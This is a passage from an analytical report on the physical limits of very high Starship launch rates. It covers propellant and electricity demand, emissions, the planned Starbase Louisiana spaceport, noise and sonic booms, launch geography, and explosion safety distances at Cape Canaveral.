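| 1 million | 1,030 | 3,870 | 2,240 | 36% | 250% | about 1,000% |

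At up to 10,000 launches a year, propellant supply is mainly a local problem. The extra demand would be very small for the gas industry, and two large LNG plants could liquefy all of the methane. Producing the oxygen would take about 21 plants of the largest size yet built, each making around 5,000 t a day. That is a large number, but the industry has built plants on this scale for refineries and coal-to-chemicals projects.

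At 100,000 launches a year, rockets would use about as much oxygen as all other industries combined. At a million, they would use ten times as much, which would require more than 2,000 of the largest oxygen plants. The natural gas industry would have to produce a third more than it does now. The electricity needed would be about 7% of what the world now generates, somewhat more than India produces.

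The table counts only what the rockets carry at lift-off, so real demand would be higher. Some propellant boils off while chilling the pipes and tanks, and engine tests burn some too. Weather and faults also stop some countdowns after loading has begun, and SpaceX's plans for Complex 37 allow for this in 20% of launch attempts, according to NASASpaceflight. However, a plant next to the pad can recapture vapour and liquefy it again, which is hard to do when trucks deliver the propellant.

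The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. A million launches a year would use 3.9 billion tonnes, or about one part in 300,000. Burning coal, oil and gas already uses nearly ten times that amount. The supply of oxygen for rockets is therefore limited by the number of air-separation plants and the power to run them, not by the amount of oxygen in the air.

Fossil methane, by contrast, is finite. Proved reserves would last about 46 years at today's rate of use, or about 34 years with an additional million launches a year. Companies keep finding more gas, so the supply could last longer, but if launches kept growing past a million a year, reserves would become a limit fairly soon.

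### Energy burned and energy gained

The methane for one launch releases about 51.5 terajoules (TJ) when it burns, at 50 megajoules per kilogram. To see how much of this ends up in the cargo, add the energy of its motion to the energy needed to lift it:

energy per kilogram = ½v² + GM(1/R − 1/r)

where R is the Earth's radius and r the radius of the orbit. For an orbit at 275 km, the first term is 30 megajoules and the second only 2.6. The 150 t of cargo therefore gains 4.9 TJ, or nearly 10% of the energy in the fuel. The ship and its landing propellant gain another 8%. Almost all of the rest goes into the exhaust, as heat and motion.

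A million launches a year would burn 51.5 exajoules of methane, about 8% of humanity's current energy use. At 10,000 launches a year, the share would be less than 0.1%.

The rocket's fuel is a small part of the energy budget for these satellites, which should last about five years. One launch's worth of SpaceX's light satellites (15 MW) would use as much energy in 40 days as the rocket burned. With the heavier satellites in Forethought's scenarios, it would take a little over five months.

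### Methane from air and water

Operators could avoid fossil gas by making methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen. The French chemist Paul Sabatier discovered the reaction in the late 1890s:

CO₂ + 4 H₂ → CH₄ + 2 H₂O

The Sabatier reaction runs over a nickel catalyst at 300 to 400 °C and gives off heat. SpaceX has long been interested in it because it could also make fuel on Mars, where the atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide.

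Making a tonne of methane takes half a tonne of hydrogen and 2.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Splitting water to make the hydrogen uses about 26 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity. Capturing the carbon dioxide from the air takes perhaps another 4 MWh, with heat from the methane-forming reaction supplying some of the energy needed. The total of 30 MWh is more than twice the energy the methane releases when it burns, and a hundred times the energy needed to liquefy a tonne of natural gas.

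That comes to 31 GWh per launch. Launching at the four reference rates would take about 31, 310, 3,100 and 31,000 TWh a year. The third figure is a tenth of the electricity the world now generates each year, and the fourth is all of it.

Splitting water to make the fuel also yields oxygen, 8 kg for every kilogram of hydrogen or 4 t for each tonne of methane. The reference rocket carries 3.76 t of oxygen per tonne of methane, so the electrolysers would supply slightly more oxygen than it needs. SpaceX would no longer need to separate air, though it would still have to liquefy the oxygen. Using the hydrogen itself as rocket fuel would avoid having to make methane, but it has other problems, including the water vapour it leaves in the upper atmosphere.

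Today's carbon-capture and electrolysis plants are far too small to supply this much fuel. Stratos, a very large air-capture plant in Texas, is designed to capture 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, enough to make fuel for fewer than 180 launches. Launching 10,000 times a year would take over 5 million tonnes of hydrogen from electrolysis, several times what the world now makes that way.

In an economy that grew a hundredfold, though, 31,000 terawatt-hours would be a small amount, and automated factories could make solar panels and electrolysers in vast numbers. Synthetic methane would also remain worthwhile for orbital computing, because making one launch's propellant would take only about as much electricity as 15 MW of satellites produce in three months, or as the heavier kind produce in a year. Running out of fossil gas would therefore not cap launches, but it would make every flight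 use about 15 times as much electricity.

### Carbon dioxide and leaking methane

The engines emit 2,830 t of carbon dioxide per launch. On-site turbines burning fossil gas to generate electricity for the liquids would add about 900 t.

Florida Media Now's *SpaceX Starship Approved To Launch From Kennedy Space Center* (2026) reports a still higher figure from US regulators for Complex 39A: about 217,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions a year for 44 launches, or about 4,900 tons per launch. The site's approval also covers up to 88 engine tests a year, which may explain part of the difference.

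Leaks are harder to estimate. Methane escapes from wells, pipelines, compressors and tanks, and studies of the US gas industry have mostly found losses of between 1% and 3%. Over 20 years, a tonne of fossil methane warms the planet more than 80 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Over a century, it warms the planet about 30 times as much, because most of the methane disappears within a couple of decades.

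If 2% of the methane leaked on the way to the rocket, each launch would release about 21 t. Over a century, that is equivalent to 620 t of carbon dioxide, which adds 22% to the engines' emissions. Over 20 years, it is equivalent to 1,700 t, which adds 60%. At a leak rate of 3.3%, the leaked methane would cause as much warming over 20 years as the carbon dioxide from the burned fuel.

Launch sites can add to this. Clark quotes the draft environmental statement for Complex 39A, in which officials wrote that some surplus gas "would boil off like a natural gas line venting". Capturing or burning that gas is cheap compared with launching a rocket, so operators with high launch rates could largely prevent the venting.

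A million launches a year with 2% leakage would release 21 million tonnes of methane, about a sixth of what the world's energy industry now emits. The damage from this methane and the carbon dioxide would set a limit on launches, but a fairly soft one, since better valves and synthetic methane could prevent most of the damage.

### Nitrogen, helium and water

Launch sites use liquid nitrogen to chill propellant and gaseous nitrogen to flush pipes. Making a tonne of oxygen yields over 3 t of nitrogen as a by-product, so the supply is ample, but liquefying it takes electricity. If launches used nitrogen and oxygen in the ratio that the tanks at Complex 37 will hold, each launch would need 1,500 t of nitrogen and a third more electricity than the table shows.

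Starship mostly avoids the need for helium, which many rockets, including Falcon 9, use to keep their tanks under pressure as they drain. It pressurises its main tanks with warm methane and oxygen from the engines instead. Helium could otherwise have been a serious limit, because the world produces only about 30,000 t a year, nearly all of it from a few gas fields. Even if hospitals and chipmakers gave up theirs, a million launches a year could use no more than 30 kg each. At the highest launch rates, operators would have to eliminate any remaining uses of helium or recover it. Oxygen plants big enough for a million launches a year could in principle extract about 12 kg of helium per launch from the air.

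Global water supply would not limit launches. A deluge system sprays the pad at lift-off to absorb heat and noise, and at Complex 39A it will use about 518,000 litres per launch, according to Florida Media Now. At that rate, a million launches a year would use about half a cubic kilometre of water, compared with the roughly 4,000 cubic kilometres the world withdraws annually. Runoff is the main concern, because at a busy site it could harm a small lagoon or wetland.

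### How fast the plants could go up

A large air separation plant usually takes two to three years from order to first oxygen, and a large LNG plant four to five years from the final investment decision. Smaller projects can be faster. On SpaceX's schedule, Starpipe would take about seven months to build. The environmental statement for Complex 37 allowed 12 months for two pads and all of their tanks. NASASpaceflight thought this schedule was optimistic, because a single pad at Starbase was still unfinished after about 20 months.

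AI could shorten the design stage the most. Engineers spend many months fitting a plant to its site, checking the drawings and writing safety studies, and capable software could do much of this in days. Robots working around the clock could also speed up welding and assembly. Equipment supply may be the worse bottleneck, because only a handful of companies make the large aluminium heat exchangers these plants need, and only a few make the biggest compressors. Building thousands of oxygen plants would first require many more factories to make this equipment.

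Physical processes limit how fast a few construction steps can go. Crews must cool a new plant over days so that its metal does not crack, and concrete needs weeks to reach full strength. These delays are short compared with today's construction times, so an industry that had automated everything else might build an oxygen plant in well under a year.

Gas projects for rockets also need approval, and some have been delayed or rejected. SpaceX proposed a gas treatment system and a liquefier at Starbase in 2021, but dropped both after the public comment period, according to FAA's *Final PEA Executive Summary* (2022). The company added a liquefier back to its plans three years later. In Florida, state regulators suspended the pipeline's proposed tariff on 24 August 2026 to allow more time to review it, and Boyer reports that the case was still open in October. Two energy companies also proposed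 a plant in the area to liquefy gas for rockets and cruise ships by 2029, but the Port Canaveral Authority voted it down in March 2026, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Port Canaveral Authority Votes Down Proposed LNG Facility* (2026).

Governments can also speed things up. Oil & Gas Watch's *SpaceX gets into gas pipeline business to fuel rockets* reports that in July 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would let the transportation secretary waive requirements under 13 environmental laws for launches and re-entries. Opponents worry about the Indian River Lagoon, a fragile stretch of coastal water beside the Florida launch sites.

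If launches double every year, companies whose oxygen plants take three years to build must plan for eight times the current launch rate, long before they know whether there will be enough rockets and cargo. If the plants take one year to build, companies only have to plan for twice the current rate.

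## Starbase Louisiana and the capacity of launch pads

No spaceport today could handle even 1,000 Starship launches a year. On 25 August 2026, SpaceX announced one meant to handle about 10,000, on the marshy coast of Vermilion Parish, Louisiana. The site covers 125,000 acres, or about 506 square kilometres. Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus* lists five launch complexes with two pads each. SpaceX expects to start construction in 2027 and launch as early as 2029, although Willson's *SpaceX unveils plans for massive Louisiana launch site* (2026) reports an opening in 2030.

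Musk wrote on X that Starbase Louisiana would ultimately have over a dozen launch towers and more than 30 flights a day (Hong, 2026, *SpaceX says it’s building its largest spaceport yet*). Thirty flights a day is one every 48 minutes, or 10,950 launches carrying 1.64 million tonnes a year. With 12 towers, each would launch once every 9.6 hours. If both stages return to the site, the towers would also have to catch up to 60 vehicles a day.

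Musk has estimated that Starship will reach 30 launches a day by 2030, according to Dinner (2026), in *Starbase Louisiana*. Starship has flown four times so far in 2026, so launches would have to grow about sevenfold every year for four years. SpaceX has not committed to reaching that rate, and it can end its lease at any time for $1,000, according to Nolan (2026), in *From ‘pinky promises’ to reality*. The FAA also seems unsure how many launches to expect, since its forecasts range from 500 to 10,000 a year, according to Johnson (2026), in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too*.

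### What a launch tower does between flights

A Starship tower is both a launch pad and a landing site. Between one launch and the next, it goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Catch.** The booster returns about seven minutes after lift-off. The tower's arms catch it and lower it onto the launch mount it has just left.
2. **Inspection.** Crews drain the leftover propellant and check the 33 engines, the tanks and the plumbing for damage.
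3. **Stacking.** The arms lift a ship onto the booster. This is normally not the ship that has just flown, which may have to stay in orbit for most of a day before it can return.
4. **Payload loading.** Workers put up to 150 t of satellites into the ship. They would probably do this in a building before stacking, because doing it on the pad would tie up the tower.
5. **Fuelling.** Everyone leaves, and pumps load 4,900 t of propellant. SpaceX does this in under an hour on its test flights, at around 1.5 t a second.
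6. **Launch.** The rocket clears the tower within seconds.
7. **Cooling and repair.** A water spray protects the steel under the engines. Crews then check the steel, the arms and the hoses, and refill the water tanks.

Crews can do some of the last step while the booster is away, but not much in seven minutes. If fuelling takes an hour, and stacking and catching take three, a 9.6-hour cycle leaves between five and six hours for everything else, including all repairs. Nobody has come close to turning around a rocket of any size this quickly.

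| What was reused | Time between launches |
|---|---|
| Starship booster, Flights 7 and 9 (2025) | 131 days |
| Starship pad, Flights 5 and 6 (2024) | 37 days |
| Falcon 9 booster (March 2025) | 9 days |
| Falcon 9 pad in Florida (2025) | about 2 days |
| Soviet pad at Baikonur, Vostok 3 and 4 (1962) | just under 24 hours |
| Starbase Louisiana with 12 towers (planned) | 9.6 hours |

The Soviet example is encouraging because the Soviets did it more than 60 years ago, with a new rocket for each launch and almost no computers. But Vostok weighed less than a tenth as much as Starship, and no part of it returned to land on the pad. Falcon 9 boosters also land away from the launch pad, so SpaceX can inspect one without rushing while another launches.

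Catching rockets at the tower saves time but puts the tower at risk. On Flight 6, the launch damaged critical hardware on the tower, and automatic checks sent the booster into the Gulf instead, as Hart, Gee and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking a Starship launch and associated sonic booms*, describe. A booster that crashed into the tower could do much worse. The average number of towers out of service would be

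towers out = catches per day × chance that a catch wrecks the tower × days to rebuild

If one catch in 1,000 wrecked a tower and rebuilding took six months, 60 catches a day would put about 11 towers out of service at any time, which is nearly all of them. To keep that average to one tower, SpaceX could have no more than one such accident in about 11,000 catches. Six months may be optimistic, since SpaceX took 15 months to get a Florida pad back into use after a Falcon 9 exploded there in 2016. Robots could speed up rebuilding, and SpaceX could also build spare towers or towers that only catch.

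Much of the time lost at existing spaceports has little to do with pads. *SCRUBBED* (Colvin, Kim and Rao, 2026), a study commissioned by an industry group, draws on interviews with launch companies and officials. Interviewees described queues at Cape Canaveral for the buildings where companies prepare satellites, and said the Cape had only two propellant vendors. Rockets there travel to the pad at under 5 miles an hour, which can take four hours, and they have to wait if another company's test closes the road. Procedures can matter as much as construction. Two interviewees credited an automated flight safety system with helping the Cape go from about 20 launches in 2017 to nearly 100 in 2024.

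SpaceX would have Starbase Louisiana to itself, so it would not have to wait for other users to launch. Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX in Louisiana* lists a deep-water port, an airport and vehicle processing on the site, so rockets and satellites would not need to depend on narrow coastal roads. The pads would still interfere with each other, because an explosion at one could endanger people and equipment at the next.

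### Storms and sinking ground

Rockets can't launch through thunderstorms, partly because a rocket and its exhaust can trigger lightning. Coastal Louisiana has thunderstorms on about 70 days a year. If launches stopped for three hours on each of those days, the site would lose 210 hours, or only 2.4% of the year. High winds and fog would add to this. Stopping all the towers at once is a bigger problem than the lost hours, because ships in orbit still have to come down. The site would need spare capacity to catch up afterwards.

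Hurricanes are rarer but worse. One passes close to this stretch of coast about once a decade, and in 2005 Hurricane Rita pushed roughly three metres of seawater over the south of the parish. Even a near miss would make SpaceX drain the tanks, move the rockets indoors and send most of its workers inland. A week's closure would prevent 210 launches carrying 31,500 t of cargo, around ten times the mass the world launched in 2025.

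The ground is also sinking. Louisiana has lost about 5,000 square kilometres of coastal land since the 1930s, and SpaceX says that the coast "is disappearing at one of the fastest rates in the country", as SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Introduces New Louisiana Starbase* (2026) reports. Subsidence averages about 9 mm a year and the sea is rising by about 4 mm a year, which together would lower the site by about 40 cm relative to the sea over 30 years. Builders can rest towers and tanks on long piles, but they would have to do the same for pipelines and roads or keep raising them. The marsh also weakens storm surges, and SpaceX has promised to restore thousands of acres of it.

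All of this makes the site more expensive but doesn't put a firm cap on launches. Louisiana's oil and gas companies have kept large plants running on the same coast for decades.

### Texas and Florida: 145 launches a year, perhaps 576

SpaceX already has environmental clearance for 145 Starship launches a year from its other sites, 25 in Texas and 120 in Florida. (Bergin's *FAA advances approval for up to 44 Starship launches from 39A* gives the total as 146, but the site figures add up to 145.) At the reference payload, those launches would lift about 21,750 t a year. SpaceX still needs launch licences and working pads.

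The number of launches allowed in Texas may rise. FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) describes SpaceX's request in two phases. The first would allow 100 launches and 200 landings a year, on any day of the week. The second, "within several years", would allow 456 launches and 912 landings a year, with launches only from Monday to Friday. The FAA does not explain why there would be no weekend launches, but a public beach lies next to the pads. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, according to FAA's *SpaceX Starship Super Heavy Project at the Boca Chica Launch Site*.

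There are about 260 weekdays in a year, so 456 launches means 1.75 each weekday. Two pads would each have to launch once every 27 hours on weekdays, nearly twice as fast as Falcon 9's best. Texas and Florida together could then launch 576 times a year and lift 86,400 t, a little over half of the lowest reference rate.

Colvin and colleagues compared the present permits with the satellites that American companies have asked to launch. They found that these satellites, including the proposed data centres, would require 6,813 launches a year by the largest rockets, which they assume carry 100 t. If the satellites in large constellations weigh only 30% of what the companies have stated, the number falls to 2,041. Both numbers are far above 576, but a single site launching at Louisiana's planned rate would cover either.

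American policy goals are far below such plans. A White House policy from August 2026 endorses a goal of 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030, compared with 176 orbital launch attempts in 2025, according to SpacePolicyOnline. Starbase Louisiana alone would exceed the goal about twentyfold, since each flight counts as at least one launch and one re-entry.

### Noise and sonic booms

About 200 people live year-round in Pecan Island, roughly six miles (9.7 km) from the planned pads. At a meeting there, Craig Pitre, a retired welder, told SpaceX's engineers that "there are consequences behind thrust and power." Noise is the consequence that people near a launch site experience most regularly. It is a damage limit, because launches from extra pads only add to the noise.

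Two kinds of noise reach the neighbours. The first is engine noise at launch and landing. Bradley and Wilmer (2024) modelled it for SpaceX in *Starship Noise Assessment for Flight and Test Operations at Starbase*, and estimated 115 decibels (dB) about 3 miles from the pad and at least 100 dB out to about 8 miles. These are A-weighted levels, which give more weight to the frequencies that people hear best.

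The second is the sonic boom from each returning stage, which comes down faster than sound. Gee, Pulsipher and colleagues (2024), in *Starship super heavy acoustics*, measured both kinds on Flight 5, the first flight on which the tower caught a booster. Their microphones stood between 9.7 and 35.5 km from the Texas pad. The booster's boom exceeded 10 pounds per square foot (psf) at 10 km. Ten psf is a sudden pressure jump of about 480 pascals, or half a percent of normal air pressure.

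At 35 km, the total A-weighted sound of the Starship launch was 18 dB lower than predicted. But low-frequency rumble, which people feel more than hear, was up to 9 dB louder than predicted (Warren, 2024, *New study reveals Starship’s true sound levels*). Warren also reports that one Starship launch makes at least as much noise as ten Falcon 9 launches, and that the landing booster was as loud at its peak as the whole rocket at lift-off.

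### How many launches a village could bear

US regulators judge repeated noise by the day-night average sound level (DNL). It spreads the sound of all events evenly over 24 hours and counts each event between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. as ten:

DNL = SEL + 10 × log₁₀(daytime events + 10 × night events) − 49.4

SEL, the sound exposure level, is the total sound energy of one event expressed as if it had all arrived in one second. The last term averages that energy over the 86,400 seconds in a day. The FAA considers housing compatible with a DNL of up to 65 dB.

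Bradley and Wilmer found that 25 launches a year in Texas, with their associated landings and engine tests, would keep average noise at homes below 65 dB. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, increasing to 456 launches a year would add about 13 dB, and increasing to 10,950 would add 26 dB, if the mix of day and night launches stayed the same.

For Pecan Island, 100 dB is a reasonable guess for the SEL of one launch. Bradley and Wilmer's model implies more than that at six miles, but real levels farther out were well below the model's. If half of 30 daily launches took place at night, the DNL would be

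100 + 10 × log₁₀(15 + 150) − 49.4 ≈ 73 dB

Staying within the 65 dB limit would allow only five launches a day, or about 1,800 a year. Launching only in the daytime would raise this to 27 a day, nearly the planned rate, but landings would reduce that number. The result is also very sensitive to the guessed SEL. If the real SEL were 92 dB, 30 launches a day would just meet the limit.

An average also doesn't reflect how startling a boom is. In 1964 the FAA exposed Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months, mostly of 1 to 2 psf. By the end, about a quarter of the residents said they could not learn to live with them. Pecan Island could get 30 booster booms a day at several times that pressure, plus 30 weaker ones from ships. In Ventura County, California, residents who complain about Falcon 9 hear at most about five booms a month, according to the Acoustical Society of America's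 *Here Comes the Boom!*.

Booms can also damage houses. Bradley and Wilmer expected no damage off the Texas site, but they were assessing engine noise. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *SpaceX Starship’s Sonic Boom Creates Risk of Structural Damage, Test Finds* (2024) reports that the measured boom was strong enough to put property near Starbase at risk. Estimates often used in US environmental reviews put the chance that a 10 psf boom breaks a given window between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. At the lower figure, a house with ten windows and 30 such booms a day would lose a window every three or four days. The rate would fall once the weak panes had broken, because well-fitted glass usually survives 10 psf. Booms also vary a lot from place to place. On Flight 5, car alarms went off 10.1 and 16.6 km from the pad but not at 14.5 km, where the boom was stronger.

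Nolan (2026) reports in *'History repeats itself'* that Texans near Starbase say launches have already damaged their homes. Some have sued, according to Scientific American's *SpaceX to expand beyond Texas Starbase with new Louisiana spaceport*. Such lawsuits are one way for neighbours to limit launches, but Louisiana has weakened it with a law that shields aerospace companies from lawsuits over launches.

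SpaceX's representatives conceded at the meeting that 30 launches a day would also block residents' access to the marsh. Launches at that rate would be 48 minutes apart if evenly spaced, so temporary closures lasting longer than that would overlap and keep the marsh closed continuously.

SpaceX could avoid much of the conflict by buying out the village for very little compared with $100 billion. Its own workers would be harder to move away, because the company plans to house them and their families on the site, which covers 506 square kilometres and would be only 22 km across if it were square. At 20 km, the booster's boom is still about 50% louder than Concorde's, according to Warren. Bradley and Wilmer based their limit for hearing protection on less than 15 minutes of loud noise a day, which 30 launches and 60 landings could easily exceed.

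### Latitude and launch direction

Coasts differ in which orbits they can reach. A rocket that flies straight into orbit follows

cos(inclination) = cos(latitude) × sin(launch direction)

where the inclination is the orbit's tilt to the equator and the launch direction is a compass bearing, with 90° for due east. The lowest tilt a site can reach directly equals its latitude. Starbase in Texas lies at 26° north, and SpaceX proposes launch directions from 40° to 115°. That gives tilts of 26° to 55°, which includes the 30-degree orbits planned for about half of the million data-centre satellites. It excludes the sun-synchronous orbits planned for the rest.

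Louisiana is better placed for sun-synchronous launches. A rocket launched from Pecan Island into such an orbit would head slightly west of south and cross about 1,300 km of open Gulf before reaching southern Mexico. But Pecan Island lies at 29.6° north, so a 30-degree orbit requires launching almost due east, and that path reaches Florida after about 900 km. The rocket could head farther south at first and turn later, but this "dogleg" uses propellant and so reduces the payload.

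The Earth's spin also affects payload. The ground moves east at 465 metres per second at the equator and at about 400 in Louisiana. For the reference rocket, moving an eastward launch from Louisiana to the equator would add only about 5 t to the 150 t payload. Sun-synchronous orbits run slightly against the spin, which would cut the payload to roughly 110 t. High-latitude sites such as Alaska or northern Norway would work as well as Louisiana for these orbits.

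Timing also limits launches. The sunniest orbits follow the line between day and night, and to enter one, a rocket has to launch near dawn or dusk, when that line passes over the site. Each hour of delay turns the orbit by 15 degrees. A tower could therefore launch to these orbits only about twice a day, however fast its crews worked, and any other launches would have to go to other orbits.

### From one site to ninety

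At Louisiana's planned rate, 100,000 launches a year would require about nine sites, and a million would require 91. The 91 sites would cover 46,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Denmark. At $100 billion each, they would cost about $9 trillion, less than a tenth of current annual world output.

Finding enough coast is harder than finding enough land, because launch noise spreads well beyond the site boundary. If each site is 20 km wide and needs 20 km without towns on each side, 91 sites take up about 5,500 km of shoreline. Australia alone has more than 25,000 km, much of it nearly empty, so the world has enough coast in principle.

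Much of the coastline is unsuitable, however. Eastward launches need open sea to the east, which rules out most west-facing coasts. Returning ships usually come in from the west, so on an east-facing coast they cross the land behind the site. Northern Brazil, Somalia, Mozambique, eastern Madagascar and parts of northern Australia have coastlines of the right shape and are close to the equator. Several of these places lack ports and gas supplies, and all have people or wildlife that 30 launches a day would disturb. Starbase Louisiana lies between two state wildlife refuges, on one of the most productive stretches of coast for migrating ducks.

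Nine sites seem achievable if a few governments want them. Ninety would probably require some countries to accept a dozen or more each. Fewer sites would be needed if each had more towers, which depends on how far apart the towers must stand, or if each tower launched more often. If towers launched every three hours instead of every 9.6, about 28 sites would be enough for a million launches a year, but people near each site would hear launches about three times as often.

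### Launching from the sea

Offshore platforms would move the noise away from people. Italy launched satellites from a platform off Kenya between 1967 and 1988. Sea Launch, an international company, later converted an oil rig into a self-propelled launch platform, sailed it to the equator in the Pacific and launched 36 rockets from it between 1999 and 2014. One exploded on the platform in 2007, and launches resumed a year later. SpaceX bought two oil rigs for Starship in 2020 but sold them without using them.

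At 2.5 launches per tower per day, a million launches a year would take about 1,100 platforms with one tower each. The oil industry has installed roughly 12,000 platforms, so the number is not absurd, although a platform that catches and launches Starships would be larger and more complicated than most oil platforms. If each needed 20 km of clear water in every direction, all 1,100 would take up 0.4% of the ocean.

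Supplying the platforms would be the main difficulty. One large LNG tanker could carry a month's methane for one platform. Oxygen is bulkier, and each platform would need 9,700 t a day, the output of nearly two of the largest air separation plants yet built. Nobody has put plants of that size on a ship, but Shell's *Prelude*, a floating gas plant off Australia, can liquefy 3.6 million tonnes of gas a year, enough methane for nearly four platforms. Ships would also have to bring about 375 t of satellites to each platform every day. Waves are also a problem, because the tower's arms have to catch a rocket with an accuracy of about a metre while the tower is moving. Fixed platforms in shallow water avoid this, and the northern Gulf has a wide, shallow shelf just off Louisiana.

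## Explosions, debris and safety distances at Cape Canaveral

The number of launch towers that fit on one site depends on how far apart they must stand in case a rocket explodes. At Cape Canaveral in Florida, SpaceX, Blue Origin, United Launch Alliance (ULA) and several newer companies share a strip of coast, often with only a few kilometres between pads. The US Space Force, which runs the range, supported 109 launches there in 2025 and expects 500 to 1,000 a year by 2036, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Blue Origin Rocket Explosion the Largest Ever at Cape Canaveral*.

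That explosion happened at 9 p.m. on 28 May 2026, when Blue Origin's New Glenn blew up on its pad during an engine test. New Glenn's first stage burns methalox, as Starship's does. Nobody was hurt, because the Space Force had closed the roads and cleared the area beforehand. Debris flew as far as half a mile (800 m), and the blast broke windows in a museum hangar, according to the Miami Herald's *Space Force digs in to uncover extent of Blue Origin New Glenn* (2026). Less than 12 hours later, SpaceX launched from a pad six miles (10 km) to the north.

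### How the size of a blast area depends on propellant

Safety analysts estimate how much TNT would produce the same blast as the rocket's propellant, then work out how far away people need to be. A common form of the calculation is

distance = 20 × (propellant mass × TNT equivalent)^(1/3)

with the distance in metres and the mass in kilograms. The TNT equivalent is a fraction: at 10%, a tonne of propellant explodes like 100 kg of TNT. The cube root appears because a blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. Eight times as much propellant therefore needs only twice the distance.

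The factor of 20 comes from US rules for storing large amounts of explosives near homes. At the resulting distance, the pressure jump is about 6 kilopascals, about 13 times that of the booster's sonic boom at 10 km. A jump of this size breaks windows and damages walls but rarely causes serious injury.

New Glenn carries roughly 1,300 t of propellant. According to FOX 10 Phoenix's *What's next for Blue Origin*, the Space Force used a TNT equivalent of 100%. With that value, the formula gives 2.2 km, or about 7,160 feet. The actual blast area measured 7,172 feet. The close match suggests this is a radius, although several news reports call it a diameter.

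The Space Force plans on a safety distance of 12,000 feet (3.7 km) for Starship. This is consistent with the 6,350 t of propellant in the planned fourth version, again counted at 100% of its weight in TNT. The distance for the reference rocket would be 3.4 km.

A lower TNT equivalent would allow many more towers on the same site. The table shows how many would fit on a square site with the area of Starbase Louisiana if each had to stand the full safety distance from the others and from the boundary.

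| TNT equivalent | Distance for the reference rocket | Area cleared | Towers per site | Sites for a million launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4 km | 36 km² | 25 | 44 |
| 25% | 2.1 km | 14 km² | about 80 | 14 |
| 10% | 1.6 km | 8 km² | about 170 | 7 |

The last column assumes that each tower launches every 9.6 hours, as SpaceX plans for Louisiana. Even at 100%, the site has room for twice the dozen towers that Musk has mentioned. With 170 towers, noise would be a much bigger problem than space.

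### Why nobody agrees on methalox

US military standards rate kerosene and liquid oxygen as equivalent to about 10% of their mass in TNT. They mix poorly because liquid oxygen is cold enough to freeze kerosene. Methane and oxygen are liquid at nearly the same temperature and dissolve in each other in any proportion. Blackwood's *An Interim Set of TNT Curves for LOX/LNG Explosions* reports preliminary tests in which this mixture behaved as a sensitive high explosive and produced higher blast pressures than a similar mass of C-4, a military explosive.

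In principle, methalox could explode with more energy than the same mass of TNT. The methane in one reference rocket holds as much energy as 12,300 t of TNT, which is 2.5 times the mass of the rocket's propellant. A blast that large would require nearly all of the methane and oxygen to mix before anything ignited them. In a real accident, hot engines or torn metal would probably ignite the propellant much sooner, and most of it would burn in a fireball.

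The New Glenn explosion supports this. Researchers used its sound waves, which travelled more than 1,000 miles, to estimate that the blast was about as large as the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion, according to Live Science's *Blue Origin rocket explosion sent sound waves 1,000 miles across the US*. Estimates for Chernobyl range from about 10 t of TNT to a little over 200 t, which would put New Glenn's TNT equivalent between 1% and 20%. But a different failure, such as a leak between the tanks that went unnoticed for a minute, might give the liquids more time to mix.

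NASA, the FAA and the Space Force have been trying to measure this at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The tests use 100, 2,000 or 20,000 pounds of methane and oxygen, in tanks separated by a single wall, or bulkhead, according to the base's *NASA use Eglin to collect explosion data*. In many tests, engineers rupture the bulkhead and detonate the mixture. Others simulate the failure of a pipe that carries one propellant through the other's tank.

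The team had set off 16 explosions by 26 August 2026 and planned to finish on 16 September, according to Aerospace America's *NASA concluding study on impacts of methane rocket explosions*. Amentum, the contractor leading the tests, called the data valuable but gave no TNT equivalent. Kent Gee, who also measured Starship's noise, placed microphones up to 30 km away and found that trees and ground cover absorbed more of the sound than he expected.

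The largest test used 9 t of propellant, about 1/540 of the reference rocket's load. By the cube-root rule, an instrument 240 m from that test measures the pressure expected about 2 km from an exploding Starship, if both explosions have the same TNT equivalent per tonne of propellant. The rule can't predict whether they do, because liquids pouring out of a 70-metre booster mix differently from liquids in a small tank, and there is more time for a spark to ignite them. Accidents to full-size rockets are therefore valuable evidence.

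SpaceX argues for much smaller blast areas, based on its own evidence from methalox tests and from Starships that exploded on the ground. Tesla North's *SpaceX to Add New Starship Launch Pads at Cape Canaveral* (2025) quotes its statement that Starship "will not disrupt other launch operators". SpaceX benefits from smaller areas, but the Space Force also expects them to shrink. Colonel Brian Chatman, the range's commander, has said that data from New Glenn will help, though he doesn't know by how much. Congress has ordered the Defense Department, the Transportation Department and NASA to set up a process for determining TNT equivalents, according to Colvin and colleagues.

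### Clearing the neighbours' pads

When one company loads a rocket with propellant, other companies' workers count as the public and have to leave the blast area. Foust's *Promising to be a good neighbor* describes the blast areas in the government's environmental studies for Starship. The area for Complex 39A includes Complex 41, ULA's only working pad at the Cape. The area for Complex 37 runs from Complex 41 south to pads assigned to Relativity Space and Stoke Space, and stops just short of Blue Origin's pad.

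If Complex 41 falls inside both areas, ULA's workers would have to leave for up to 120 Starship launches and up to 88 engine tests at 39A each year, a total of 208 evacuations, or four a week. If SpaceX also has to abandon a fifth of its countdowns after loading propellant, as its plans for Complex 37 allow for, the total rises to nearly 240. If each evacuation lasted three hours, ULA would lose about 8% of the year. Road closures would cause further delays.

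On SpaceX's own maps, Complex 41 and every other active pad lie outside the blast areas for both sites. Whether ULA can work normally beside Starship therefore depends mostly on a number the Eglin tests are meant to provide.

At 30 launches a day, even small blast areas would leave other companies no time to return between evacuations. In Louisiana the only neighbours would be SpaceX's own crews. If each launch cleared the other pad at the same complex for two hours, that pad's crew would lose two of the five or six hours that each 9.6-hour cycle leaves for inspection and repairs. Robots could keep working if SpaceX was willing to risk losing them.

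### Stopping a rocket that goes off course

A rocket that fails in flight can carry its propellant into a populated area. In 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course seconds after lift-off and hit a hillside near a village, killing six people according to China.

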